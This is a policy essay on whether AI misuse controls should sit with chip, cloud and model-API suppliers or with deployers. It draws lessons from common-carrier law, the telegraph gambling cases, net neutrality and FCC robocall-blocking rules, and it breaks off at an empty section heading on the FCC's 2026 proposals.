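# Should AI safety controls sit at infrastructure chokepoints or with deployers?

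## What is a chokepoint control, and what is the alternative?

Controls against AI misuse are checks meant to stop people from using AI systems to do harm. They range from asking a new customer for a name to closing an account. Several companies operate between the AI chip factory and the chatbot user, and any of them could do some of the checking. A chokepoint control assigns the checking to a supplier that customers can hardly avoid because few others sell the same thing. The alternative is to leave it to the deployer, the business or public body that uses a model in its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a startup that sells a coding assistant.

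The choice matters because these companies differ in how much AI use they can affect and how much they know about it. A chip maker can refuse to sell to a whole country, but it doesn't know what people will ask the models that run on its chips. A bank can read every question customers ask its own chatbot but has no control over other companies' chatbots. Governments already regulate both infrastructure and use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since late 2022, though it has changed course several times, and nearly all of its states have banned nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026).

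### The layers from chip to user

AI reaches people through five layers: chips, cloud, model API, application and user. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers. "Upstream" means nearer to the chips and "downstream" nearer to the user.

Advanced models need specialised processors, both for training and for answering questions, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The research group Epoch AI puts its share at over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70% of the AI chip market, and Curl and Rozenshtein's primer gives it 80–95% of the market for chip design. The figures probably differ because the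 sources measure different things, as a share of sales need not match a share of computing power.

Nvidia's rivals weaken the chokepoint less than their growth suggests, because their chips usually come from the same manufacturer as Nvidia's, TSMC in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC makes chips for all five of the largest cloud companies, and Curl and Rozenshtein put its share of advanced chips at about 90%. Leading chip factories also depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

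Most developers rent their chips from cloud providers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share, 61%, was almost the same a year earlier. That market covers all kinds of business computing, though, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It adds that many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have depended almost entirely on those five companies.

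A model provider offers access to a model, usually through an API. Three companies receive nearly all of what businesses spend on this access. Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These figures come from a survey and market estimate by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2026* (2026), as reported in the Chinese press by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo is a partner of Anthropic, so the exact split deserves some caution.

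Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, accounted for 19% of US business use in the same estimates but only 4% of spending. Use is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Open-weight models' share of spending was smaller because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Chinese models accounted for 89% of the spending on open-weight models. A regulator who looked only at revenue would think that three companies controlled almost everything, and would miss the roughly one-fifth of use that involves open-weight models.

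The application layer is crowded. Menlo estimates that businesses worldwide spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, and anyone with an API account and some programming skill can launch a new one. These applications have too many users for any agency to monitor individually.

A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that a refusal there is hard to get around. Chip manufacture clearly fits that definition, and cloud fits it fairly well. The model API fits it only for customers who need the strongest models, because others can use an open-weight model instead. Applications don't fit it, because a person refused by one app can open another.

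A single company can operate at several layers, however. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, sells access to its Gemini models and builds AI into its own search engine and maps. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Microsoft and Amazon also reach from chips to applications. OpenAI is a model provider when a startup builds on its API and a deployer when someone opens ChatGPT. In 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought the model developer xAI, both entered Synergy's top ten of cloud providers for the first time. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX's AI business owns, so one model developer now rents a data centre to another.

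Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that rules should follow the role a company plays, whatever else the company does. That seems right, but it leaves a recurring problem with giving upstream companies the power to refuse service. A cloud provider that can cut off a model provider may also compete with it.

### Two customers with the same request

Suppose a security-testing firm and a criminal both subscribe to the same coding assistant. The small software company that sells the assistant sends users' requests through an API to a model provider, which runs the model on machines rented from a cloud provider. The security firm has a contract to break into a client's network and report how it got in. It has found a flaw in the client's web-server software and asks the assistant for code that proves an attacker could exploit it. The criminal has found the same flaw on the server of a company that hasn't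 agreed to a test, and asks for the same code in nearly the same words.

The companies along the chain see different parts of this. A data-centre operator sees little more than the number and type of chips a customer uses, when the customer uses them and how much internet traffic passes through, as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explain in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). Only companies further downstream can see the two requests.

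| Layer | What is known there about the firm and the criminal |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nothing. It knows which cloud provider bought the chips, and how many. |
| Cloud provider | Nothing. It knows the model provider, and how heavily the machines are running. |
| Model provider | The text of both requests, and the name of the software company that passed them on. Possibly nothing about who typed them. |
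| Deployer (the software company) | Two accounts, with payment details, earlier requests and uploaded files. It can ask for more, such as the firm's contract with its client. |
| User | The purpose. |

The firm and the criminal differ only in their purpose. Information about that purpose enters at the bottom of the chain, and most of it is never passed up. The deployer is closest to this information but does not automatically have it, and a criminal can forge the kind of contract that the firm could show as proof. A deployer that asks new customers only for an email address knows hardly more about their purpose than the model provider does.

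### Five things a control can do

The word "control" covers five measures, and a company can take one without the others. It can verify identity by checking who a customer is, and sometimes why they want the service, before serving them. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC. A company can also keep records of who bought what and which account sent which request. These don't stop misuse as it happens, but they give investigators evidence afterward. It can monitor content for signs of misuse, using software or human reviewers. It can refuse a request, such as one for attack code, but let the customer keep the account. Or it can cut off the customer altogether.

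A company can monitor or refuse individual requests only if it looks at what the customer writes, but a cloud provider that never sees a prompt can still check identities, record sales and close accounts.

The effect of cutting off a customer depends heavily on the layer. If the software company closes the criminal's account, one person loses an assistant. If the model provider closes the software company's account, the testing firm and every other subscriber lose theirs too. If the cloud provider drops the model provider, every app that relies on that model there may stop working. An accident in October 2025 gives some idea of the scale. A human error at Amazon's cloud business took down WhatsApp, Signal, Reddit and Snapchat and kept some people out of their bank accounts, according to Issues in Science and Technology, which counts it as a minor outage.

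The jobs can be split between layers. The software company could verify its subscribers, the model provider could scan requests and refuse some, and the cloud provider could simply identify its largest customers. Heim and colleagues suggest a similarly limited identity check, which would cover only those who directly buy large amounts of cloud capacity for AI and would barely affect ordinary consumers' privacy.

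### The case for each side

The case for upstream control starts with the small number of companies involved. A regulator can supervise three large cloud providers but not every app. Large suppliers also have the staff to comply and a reputation to lose. Controls on them can reach even criminals who are anonymous or live where no court will act, because those criminals still need a model, and the model needs chips. Heim and colleagues make this argument for computing power in particular. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and suppliers can withhold them, unlike an algorithm that is already public. They add that prevention is justified where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. But they think controls on computing power suit dangers from a few very large models, while penalties after the event probably suit most inappropriate use. A criminal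 exploiting one software flaw looks more like ordinary inappropriate use, so the argument for chip controls needs further support to apply there.

The case for downstream control is that most harm depends on circumstances that upstream companies cannot see. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the ability to write phishing emails is also the ability to write marketing copy, and that a detailed answer about viruses could help a weapon maker or a vaccine researcher. Some outputs, most clearly sexual images of children, are harmful whoever asks for them, but these are rare. For everything else, somebody has to know the customer, and a deployer can screen its customers and forbid one use while allowing others. But it may not do so, because monitoring is expensive and a small company may lack both the staff and the motive. Where new suppliers can easily enter a market, rules that bind only the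 established ones may just send criminals to a laxer competitor. I would not call either case complete, since upstream companies have the power to act but know little about how their products are used, and deployers may never collect the information they need.

### Four tests, and the use of carrier law

One of four tests for where to place a control is overblocking, which means refusing lawful and harmless use along with the misuse a company wants to stop. For example, a model provider that refuses every request for attack code blocks both criminals and firms that test their clients' security, so a client may be left with a flaw it would have paid to find.

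Liability concerns who pays when the criminal succeeds, and how the prospect of paying changes what each company does beforehand. One starting point from tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, is to find the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. This often only partly settles who should pay. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

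Legitimacy depends on whether the body that refuses access has a proper mandate, known rules and a route of appeal. A private company enforcing its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do, can lack all three. State control alone does not guarantee them. Heim and colleagues warn that officials and companies could both abuse central control over computing power, and they call for public consultation on the rules and court review.

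Circumvention means that a determined misuser gets the same help elsewhere. The obvious way for a criminal to get around a refusal is to use an open-weight model. In October 2026, the best open-weight models had the cyber capabilities that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A refusal at the API therefore delays a criminal with good hardware and skills by some months, and probably delays one without them for longer.

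Railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies raised much the same difficulty long before AI. They served the general public, and a customer they turned away often had nowhere else to go. The law treated them as common carriers, businesses that hold themselves out to serve everyone and must do so without unreasonable discrimination. Anyone who wants to give cloud or model providers the power to refuse service can learn from more than a century of disputes over what common carriers may refuse.

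It also helps to keep the five jobs separate. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes neutrality rules that would require cloud providers to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally, and it also proposes that providers verify who their customers are. These proposals are compatible because a duty to serve limits a company's ability to refuse customers or cut them off, but still lets it ask who they are. However, the essay is mainly about cloud companies that disadvantage their competitors, not about criminals, and it acknowledges that US courts struck down an attempt to apply the telecommunications rules even to broadband.

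## What must a common carrier carry, and what may it refuse?

A common carrier must serve anyone who can pay, but it has never had to carry everything. The exceptions are about as old as the duty, which English courts applied to innkeepers long before there were railways. In *R v Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper defended turning a man away on the grounds that the man was travelling on a Sunday, had arrived after the household went to bed and would not give his name. The judge rejected all of these excuses. He said innkeepers could not choose their guests or insist on a name and address, but could refuse someone who was drunk or behaved indecently.

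### Who counts as a common carrier

Carriers that offered to transport goods or passengers for the public at large originally had a further burden: they had to meet a stricter standard of care than other businesses. Shippers and travellers had no control over the safety of the journey, so the law treated the carrier much like an insurer. If it lost a parcel, it generally had to pay even if it had been careful. The leading American account of this standard is in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (*NARUC I*), a 1976 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

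Regulation of prices and service came in the late nineteenth century, when railways had something close to monopoly power. Monopoly was not a requirement for such regulation, since Congress put trucking under similar rules in 1935 although many firms competed for that business.

The Communications Act of 1934 applied the same ideas to interstate telephone and telegraph service. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable rates. Section 202 forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among customers, so a carrier may still make reasonable distinctions, such as charging less for a service that costs less to provide. The Act defines a common carrier circularly, as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", so courts went back to older case law for a test.

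In *NARUC I*, state regulators challenged a decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license businesses that would sell radio dispatch services, of the kind taxi companies use, without regulating them as common carriers. The court asked whether the businesses would offer to serve all potential customers "indifferently", meaning without picking and choosing. It saw no sign that they would, and upheld the FCC on this point.

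A company can meet this test even if only a small part of the public can use its service. It can turn away business when it has no capacity left, or when the business isn't a type it normally accepts. But a company that decides case by case whether to deal with a customer, and on what terms, is not a common carrier. The court looked at what a company does in practice, whether or not a statute requires it to serve everyone.

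In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), known as *NARUC II*, the D.C. Circuit soon added a second condition to its test for common carriage, that customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". The case concerned two-way data services that might run on channels cable television companies had to lease out. The companies were not common carriers when they showed television programmes, but they could be for these services, because the status attaches to an activity and not to a whole company. The FCC's rules required them to accept customers in order of arrival and to prohibit gambling and obscenity on the leased channels, and the court still found common carriage. A ban on particular uses therefore does not by itself rule out common carrier status.

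Under this test, a company may have to serve everybody if it has done so in the past, but not if it has always picked its customers. This gives a business that wants to avoid the duty a reason to start screening customers early.

### Why carriers answered for so little

The law made carriers pay for lost parcels but not for what their customers did, because liability depended on control. A railway ran the trains and could prevent many accidents, but it did not control what its passengers did and could not turn them away on suspicion.

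Telegraph clerks read every message they sent, so ignorance does not explain the rule, at least for the telegraph. In 1877 the Indiana Supreme Court found no law that let a telegraph company inquire into a sender's motives. If the customer paid and the message was in decent language, the company had to send it. The judges in *Gray v. Western Union Telegraph* reasoned similarly that a carrier might innocently take a passenger it knew was travelling to deal in futures, which many people then regarded as gambling, because his purpose had no bearing on its job.

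The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Power Without Responsibility* (2008) that telephone companies had no free-speech right to discriminate among speakers. In exchange, they were not liable for the speech on their wires, because they were not speakers themselves. However, a carrier could be liable for a defamatory message if the employee who transmitted it knew, or had reason to know, that the sender had no legal right to publish it.

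### The gambling cases

Gamblers tested this arrangement more than anyone else. Bookmakers needed race results quickly, and "bucket shops", where customers bet on price movements without buying any grain or stock, needed market quotations. Both got this information by wire, and courts had to decide whether a company committed a crime by serving them and whether it could refuse to.

In 1887 the Court of Appeals of Kentucky held in *Smith v. Western Union Telegraph Co* that the company could refuse to serve a bucket shop, because a utility has no obligation to provide its facilities for illegal uses. A private objection was not enough in 1883, when the Illinois Circuit Court held in *Public Grain & Stock Exchange v. Western Union Telegraph Co* that a company supplying market quotations to others must also supply them to the complainant, even though the board of trade had told it not to.

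In 1901, Kentucky's highest court threw out an indictment of Western Union for supplying racing news to a gambling house in Louisville. "Common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals," the court said. It reasoned that sending the information was not wrong in itself, because otherwise the company would be just as guilty when it wired racing news to newspapers.

Hagan (1951), in *Wire Communications Utilities and Bookmaking*, treats the two Kentucky rulings as starting points for opposite conclusions. The results are compatible, since a company can be free to refuse a gambler and also commit no crime by serving him, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. The 1901 court said that a railway could refuse a passenger for being disorderly or putting others in danger, but not merely because the crew believed he was on his way to commit an offence.

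By the 1930s the business had grown enormously. Hagan describes one firm, Nationwide News Service, that leased AT&T lines linking 29 racetracks with 223 cities. The wire service sent news from the tracks to local distributors, who passed it to bookmakers, so the customer holding the telephone contract might never take a bet. In 1939 federal and state prosecutors began asking the telephone and telegraph companies to cut off these services.

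*People v. Brophy* (1942), a perjury case in the California Courts of Appeal, produced the broadest defence of the customer. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, wrote to the telephone company asking it to disconnect Russell Brophy and his partner, who gave out racing news over a hundred lines. The company agreed, Brophy sued to keep his service, and prosecutors later charged him with lying in that lawsuit. Two of the three appeal judges reversed his conviction because the alleged lies could not have affected the lawsuit's outcome. Warren had no power to order a cut-off, so his letter gave the company no defence. The judges added that sending racing news was legal and that only the people who used it for bookmaking broke the law. If a customer's purpose could defeat his contract, the company would have to investigate every application for a telephone.

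A year earlier, the Supreme Court of Maryland had reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Howard Sports Daily, Inc. v. Public Service Commission* (1941). Western Union carried a racing service to eleven tickers around the state, and witnesses had seen gambling at five of the sites. The court held that a telegraph company could refuse a service that promoted illegal activity, even if the company risked no punishment. It also rejected a free-press argument, because the publisher remained free to publish and was trying to make another company take part.

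The courts disagreed mainly about whether to consider only the customer's own conduct or also what others did with the information the customer supplied. Pennsylvania's supreme court considered only the customer's conduct. In 1944 it ordered telephone service for the publisher of a racing sheet because publishing the sheet was lawful, even though police had found it in every bookmaker's premises they raided over ten years. But Hagan reports that after 1939, courts everywhere except California and Pennsylvania declined to protect the racing wires. Scholars still quote the line about censors of morals, but the view it expresses mostly lost in the racing-wire cases.

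A carrier can more easily decide to refuse a service that has only illegal uses, because refusing it blocks no honest customers. For example, the California Public Utilities Commission (1969) recalled a 1952 conviction of suppliers whose racing information was useful only for illegal bookmaking. The decision is much harder for an ordinary telephone line, which also has lawful uses.

A federal judge in Washington offered the most workable compromise in a 1949 case that Hagan quotes. A utility cannot refuse people because they have criminal records or bad character. But if a railway actually knows that a passenger is travelling to commit a robbery, it may and should put him off the train. The utility must prove the criminal purpose, though only on the balance of the evidence. Under this rule, refusal depends on how the customer will use the service rather than on who he is, and the carrier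 does not have to search for criminal uses.

### Who decides that a customer is a criminal

In practice, the police often decided whether a subscriber could have telephone service. Hagan found that when the New York police told the telephone company a line was being used to take bets, the company removed the telephone, and the subscriber usually got it back only with police approval or a court order. Massachusetts regulators told one man with several convictions that he had to satisfy the police commissioner that he had "mended his ways" before he could get service. A judge in Cincinnati called the practice there "police government pure and simple".

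Innocent people lost their telephone service this way. New York courts restored service to subscribers whom juries had acquitted, and to a customer of forty years whose employee had allegedly taken bets on the office line. One judge pointed out that a telephone company had no authority to punish past crimes. In *Shillitani v. Valentine*, a trial judge praised the company's cooperation with the police but held that it could not override subscribers' legal rights. New York's highest court later said in the same case that the company could not leave the decision about service to the police and had to make it itself.

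Congress divided the work differently in the Wire Act of 1961. Under 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), a carrier must cut off or refuse service if a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, acting within its jurisdiction, notifies it in writing that someone is using, or will use, a line to illegally send or receive gambling information across state or national borders. The carrier must first give the subscriber reasonable notice, and it owes no damages for complying. The subscriber can ask a court or the relevant agency to keep the line open or restore it.

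So the carrier doesn't have to investigate, and it isn't punished for trusting the police. The weakness is that no judge has to approve the notice first, so an innocent subscriber may have to go to court to keep the line.

California's own rule was harsher, as Edgar Sokol's case shows. Sokol ran a club that legally telephoned racing predictions to members who paid five dollars in dues. On October 11, 1961, San Francisco's police chief wrote to the telephone company alleging illegal bookmaking, and the company disconnected the club two days later. Regulators restored service after another two weeks and eventually found too little evidence of illegal use, but by then the cut-off had destroyed the business.

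In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the California Supreme Court held the rule unconstitutional. It required the police to show an impartial tribunal that they had probable cause before a cut-off, as they would for a search warrant, and required that the subscriber get a prompt chance to challenge it afterwards. The state had argued that a warning would let bookmakers arrange new lines and give their customers the new numbers. The court answered that the police in this case had waited two days anyway, which was long enough to see a magistrate. It also refused to make the company pay Sokol for obeying the old rule, because companies that had to check police claims themselves would have to both investigate and judge them.

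Cut-offs continued under the new procedure. By May 1969 the California Public Utilities Commission (1969) was hearing complaints from subscribers whose cases had already gone before a magistrate.

### Does responsibility create power?

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh generalizes from these cases in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spider-Man Principle*. He argues that great responsibility also brings great power, the converse of the comic-book maxim.

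The first premise is that a company liable for its customers' wrongdoing has a reason to prevent it, which requires watching customers, investigating them and refusing some. The California Supreme Court made a similar prediction in 2007, in a suit by a man injured in a shootout at a mobile-home park against the landlord for renting to gang members. The court said that if landlords faced such claims, they would turn away families whose ethnicity, clothes or teenage children suggested a gang connection.

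Volokh then argues that companies without this responsibility mostly leave customers alone, even when they could legally refuse them, because policing costs money, mistakes bring bad publicity, and a rival can advertise that it doesn't judge anyone. If every company in the market has the responsibility, customers have no permissive rival to go to.

The power also tends to spread. A company that polices its customers hires staff whose jobs depend on it, and action against one group invites demands for action against another. Technology can have the same effect without any change in the law. In the late 1960s an American court thought it unfair to expect employers to run nationwide background checks because they were so expensive. Once the checks became cheap, many employers in effect had to run them, and people with criminal records found it harder to get work. Volokh expects AI to make screening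 customers cheap too.

Volokh sees this power as a drawback even when a company uses it against real wrongdoers, because it makes people's dealings with the company more like their dealings with the police, but with much less legal supervision. He concludes that lawmakers should weigh this drawback before making a company responsible for misuse, and should sometimes leave that responsibility with users and the police.

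Volokh qualifies this conclusion in several ways. Some responsibility may be justified despite its drawbacks. Narrow checks that a statute clearly defines, such as those for gun buyers, are less troubling than a general duty to spot bad customers. The argument does not cover companies that intend to help criminals, and businesses may still choose to refuse customers.

The last concession leaves the argument most open to criticism. Tushnet had pointed out years earlier that internet companies had power over speakers without much responsibility for how they used it. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from most claims over what their users post and from claims over material they remove in good faith. A service can delete lawful writing, or apparently keep a defamatory post online after its author asks to have it taken down. Tushnet's example of sudden deletions is LiveJournal,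 an online journal service that removed users' sexual material.

The example partly supports Volokh as well, because sexual material was an area where the law gave services less protection. Copyright law offers similar evidence, because online services can avoid damages by taking material down after a complaint, and Tushnet notes that they have no incentive to check whether the complaint is right. In one survey of 47,000 cases, fewer than 0.009% of the complaints drew a formal objection from the user. Many of those complaints may have been justified, but the figure suggests that few wrongful removals would come to light.

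Volokh therefore seems right that liability encourages refusals, though Tushnet also seems right that removing it does not prevent them. Tushnet proposes that a company freed from liability for its users should also lose some of its freedom to silence them. The old telephone companies had roughly that bargain. Tushnet doubted that Congress would ever offer internet companies the full bargain, because recruiting them as police was too popular an idea.

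### State pressure and a company's own choice

Telephone companies faced this problem again in the 1980s, when businesses began selling recorded sexual messages by phone. In Arizona, Carlin Communications offered them through Mountain Bell's "976" numbers, which let thousands of people call the same recording. A county prosecutor threatened to charge Mountain Bell under a law against giving sexual material to minors. Mountain Bell cut Carlin off and then adopted a policy of refusing all adult entertainment on 976 numbers.

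In *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the cut-off violated the First Amendment because the prosecutor's threat had made it an act of the state. But the court let the general policy stand as Mountain Bell's own business decision, so long as officials did not pressure the company to keep it. The court thought a 976 service was more like a small radio station than ordinary telephone service, so Mountain Bell had more freedom to choose what it carried.

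The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply. Mountain Bell adopted its policy soon after the threat, and a company that has just been threatened with prosecution may adopt the policy the prosecutor wanted. An official who can't lawfully ban something may get the same result by sending the company a threatening letter, and the customer then has to prove why the company acted.

Congress eventually gave the choice to subscribers. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on obscene telephone messages but struck down the ban on messages that were merely indecent. Congress then required carriers that collected the charges for indecent services to block those services, where technically feasible, unless a subscriber asked for access in writing. Adults could still listen, and carriers did not have to judge their reasons. Carriers have to do more under later duties to block illegal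 robocalls.

### Net neutrality

The most recent attempt to extend the carrier's duty was net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat internet traffic equally. The FCC's 2015 rules prohibited them from blocking or slowing lawful content and from taking payment to prioritize some traffic. The rules did not protect unlawful traffic. Companies could make reasonable efforts against copyright infringement and other illegal activity, but they were not required to search for it.

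An exception for reasonable network management let a company slow or block lawful traffic for technical reasons, such as congestion or an attack on the network. It resembles the railway's right to remove a disorderly passenger, since in both cases the customer is disrupting the service. A company could not use the exception mainly for a commercial purpose, such as slowing a competitor's video service.

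How a company held itself out to the public mattered here too. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in 2016 and declined to rehear the case the next year. Two of its judges explained at that point that the rules would not cover a company that openly sold a filtered version of the internet, because its customers would know the company was selecting what they could reach.

The FCC repealed most of the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck them down. It held that broadband is an "information service" under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, so the FCC cannot impose common-carrier duties on companies for providing it. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the Act, even when that reading changed, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws themselves. The Sixth Circuit decided only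 what the FCC could do under existing federal law. Congress could still pass neutrality rules, and California's net neutrality law remained in force.

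## When has the law made carriers screen their customers?

American telephone companies once had to connect practically every call. Between 2017 and 2025, the rules changed because of robocalls, and the companies now have to block some calls. A robocall is a call that a machine dials or that plays a recording. Many are lawful, such as a pharmacy's reminder, but criminals use them too. Americans reported losing $850 million to phone fraud in 2023, with a median loss of $1,480, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in the Federal Communications Commission's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025).

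Carriers' duty to serve posed little obstacle to blocking illegal calls. The FCC had decided in 1991, in a ruling on relay services for people with hearing and speech disabilities, that the duty did not necessarily extend to service for an illegal purpose. Blocking was still difficult because an illegal call looks much like a lawful one when it arrives. For example, a bank's fraud department and a thief impersonating it both call unexpectedly and ask about a recent payment.

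### Permission first, then a duty

In 2017, the FCC started by letting phone companies block calls that nobody could have an honest reason to make. Criminals can falsify a call's caller ID, the number it appears to come from, which is known as spoofing. Companies could block a call if its caller ID showed a number that was invalid, not assigned to any phone company, or not used by any customer. They could also block calls from a number whose owner had asked for this because it only takes incoming calls, as a government helpline might. A list of such numbers is called a do-not-originate list. Blocking all these calls harms no honest customers, as with the racing service that only illegal bookmakers could use.

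In 2020 the FCC also let companies act on suspicion by creating two safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions (FCC, 2020). One lets the terminating provider, the company that delivers a call to the recipient, block calls that its software flags as unwanted, as long as its customers can opt out. The other lets a company refuse traffic from another phone company that keeps letting bad calls through. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) explained that if the other company fails even once to meet the FCC's conditions, that is enough to justify blocking everything it sends.

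A December 2020 order (FCC, 2021) went further by protecting terminating providers that block calls across their whole network, with no opt-out, if the calls fit a pattern highly likely to be illegal. People must oversee the blocking software, and the provider must stop blocking as soon as it knows the calls are probably lawful.

The FCC made blocking compulsory in stages. In 2022 it required gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the United States, to block calls using a do-not-originate list. In February 2025 it extended the duty to every company that handles a call. Each company draws up its own list, partly because some old equipment can hold only a limited number of entries and partly because an unused number can go into service at any time. But the FCC may treat a list as unreasonable if it leaves out obvious numbers.

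The FCC considered requiring companies to block calls just because software flags them as suspicious, but it put off that mandate in the same 2025 order and has not imposed it. Companies therefore must block calls that they can identify by looking up a number, but may choose whether to block calls when they would have to guess the caller's purpose. Few requests to an AI model are as easy to classify as a telephone number that doesn't exist.

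### Caller authentication

A do-not-originate list doesn't help when a criminal spoofs a number that someone else uses. The industry responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for checking caller ID, which Congress made compulsory in the TRACED Act of 2019. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works. The originating provider, the company whose customer places the call, attaches an encrypted record containing its name and digital signature, the calling number and a grade. A grade of A means the provider knows the customer and knows that the customer may use that number, B means it knows only the customer, and C means it can vouch for neither. Other companies pass the record along to the terminating provider, which verifies it and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call.

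The grade doesn't show whether the caller is honest, so a fraudster who rents a real number from a careless company may still get an A. The system also works only on networks that use internet technology, and it depends on companies grading calls truthfully. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls from an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had vouched for a false caller ID. It later paid $1 million and agreed to collect registration records, proof of address and evidence of a real business from its customers. The FCC dealt with this misuse of AI partly through the telephone company.

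### Who has to know whom

A call may pass through several companies, each dealing directly only with its neighbours, so the rules assign duties according to a company's place in the chain. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. A company that receives calls from another company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the other company isn't sending it a high volume of illegal traffic. The terminating provider is furthest from the caller but does much of the filtering, because it can see patterns in the calls that reach its own customers.

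The FCC calls the middle duty "know your upstream provider". In telephone law, "upstream" means nearer to the caller, roughly the opposite of its meaning in the AI supply chain. The originating provider is most like an AI deployer, because it holds the customer's account.

Phone companies must also file a plan for preventing illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. They may accept calls only from companies listed there, so the FCC can cut a company off by removing it from the database. The law firm Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* describes a proposed $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications for allegedly accepting suspicious foreign calls from a company not listed in the database. According to the FCC, some of the calls impersonated financial institutions.

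### Traceback and cutting a company off

In a process called traceback, investigators find the source of a suspicious call by asking each company that carried it where it came from. Companies have 24 hours to answer, not counting weekends and holidays. In November 2026 the FCC barred eight companies from US networks for ignoring repeated requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Every other company had two days to stop accepting their calls.

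The FCC follows a slower procedure when it suspects a company of letting illegal calls onto the network. Its Enforcement Bureau first sends a notice that describes the calls as precisely as possible, gives its reasons and names the law it thinks the calls break. The company has at least 14 days to investigate, and must either block those calls and similar ones or explain why they are legal. If the answer doesn't satisfy the bureau, it issues an initial decision and gives the company at least another 14 days to respond. The bureau can then publish a final decision. Within 30 days of publication, every company that receives calls directly from the offender must refuse all of its traffic.

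The FCC's procedure gives the accused more chances to answer than the Wire Act does, though neither requires a judge to approve the cut-off beforehand. The FCC's procedure can also harm more bystanders, because a phone company that loses its connections may have many honest customers, and the notices go only to the company.

### When a company blocks a lawful call

A terminating provider that blocks calls based on software analysis must immediately send a code back towards the caller, so that a business can find out why its calls are failing. The FCC adopted this requirement in 2020 and specified which codes to use, then temporarily allowed an older one after an industry group objected. In 2025 it settled on a new code for internet-based networks, and the change took effect on March 25, 2026, according to its Federal Register notice, *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*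 (2025).

The caller can then complain for free to a contact point that the company must show on its website. The company has to give a status update within 24 hours and must promptly stop blocking if it finds it made a mistake. Customers can also request a list of the calls to their number that the company's optional filters blocked in the previous 28 days, and the company must provide it within three business days. Edgar Sokol had no such deadlines to rely on when his racing club lost its telephones for two weeks.

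But the blocking rules don't make companies publish how many lawful calls they stop, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. The industry association USTelecom did tell the FCC that companies already had to troubleshoot in some cases to get public safety calls through. A terminating provider may also deliver a call but mark it "Scam Likely", and the complaint rules cover these software-generated labels less clearly than blocking and authentication problems. A wrong label may be nearly as bad as a block for a clinic trying to reach a patient.

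### Has it worked?

Robocall complaints have fallen far more than robocalls. The FTC received more than 3.4 million robocall complaints in fiscal year 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls, including lawful ones, in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Illegal robocalls still number in the billions each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, and in August 2026 robocall volumes rose for the third month in a row.

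One explanation is that phone companies now block or label more calls before anyone answers, while criminals can still find a company willing to carry their calls. That would mean the filters have worked but customer screening has mostly failed. However, the drop in complaints is weak evidence that blocking works, because people may have given up complaining and some fraudsters have moved to text messages.

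### The FCC's proposals of 2026

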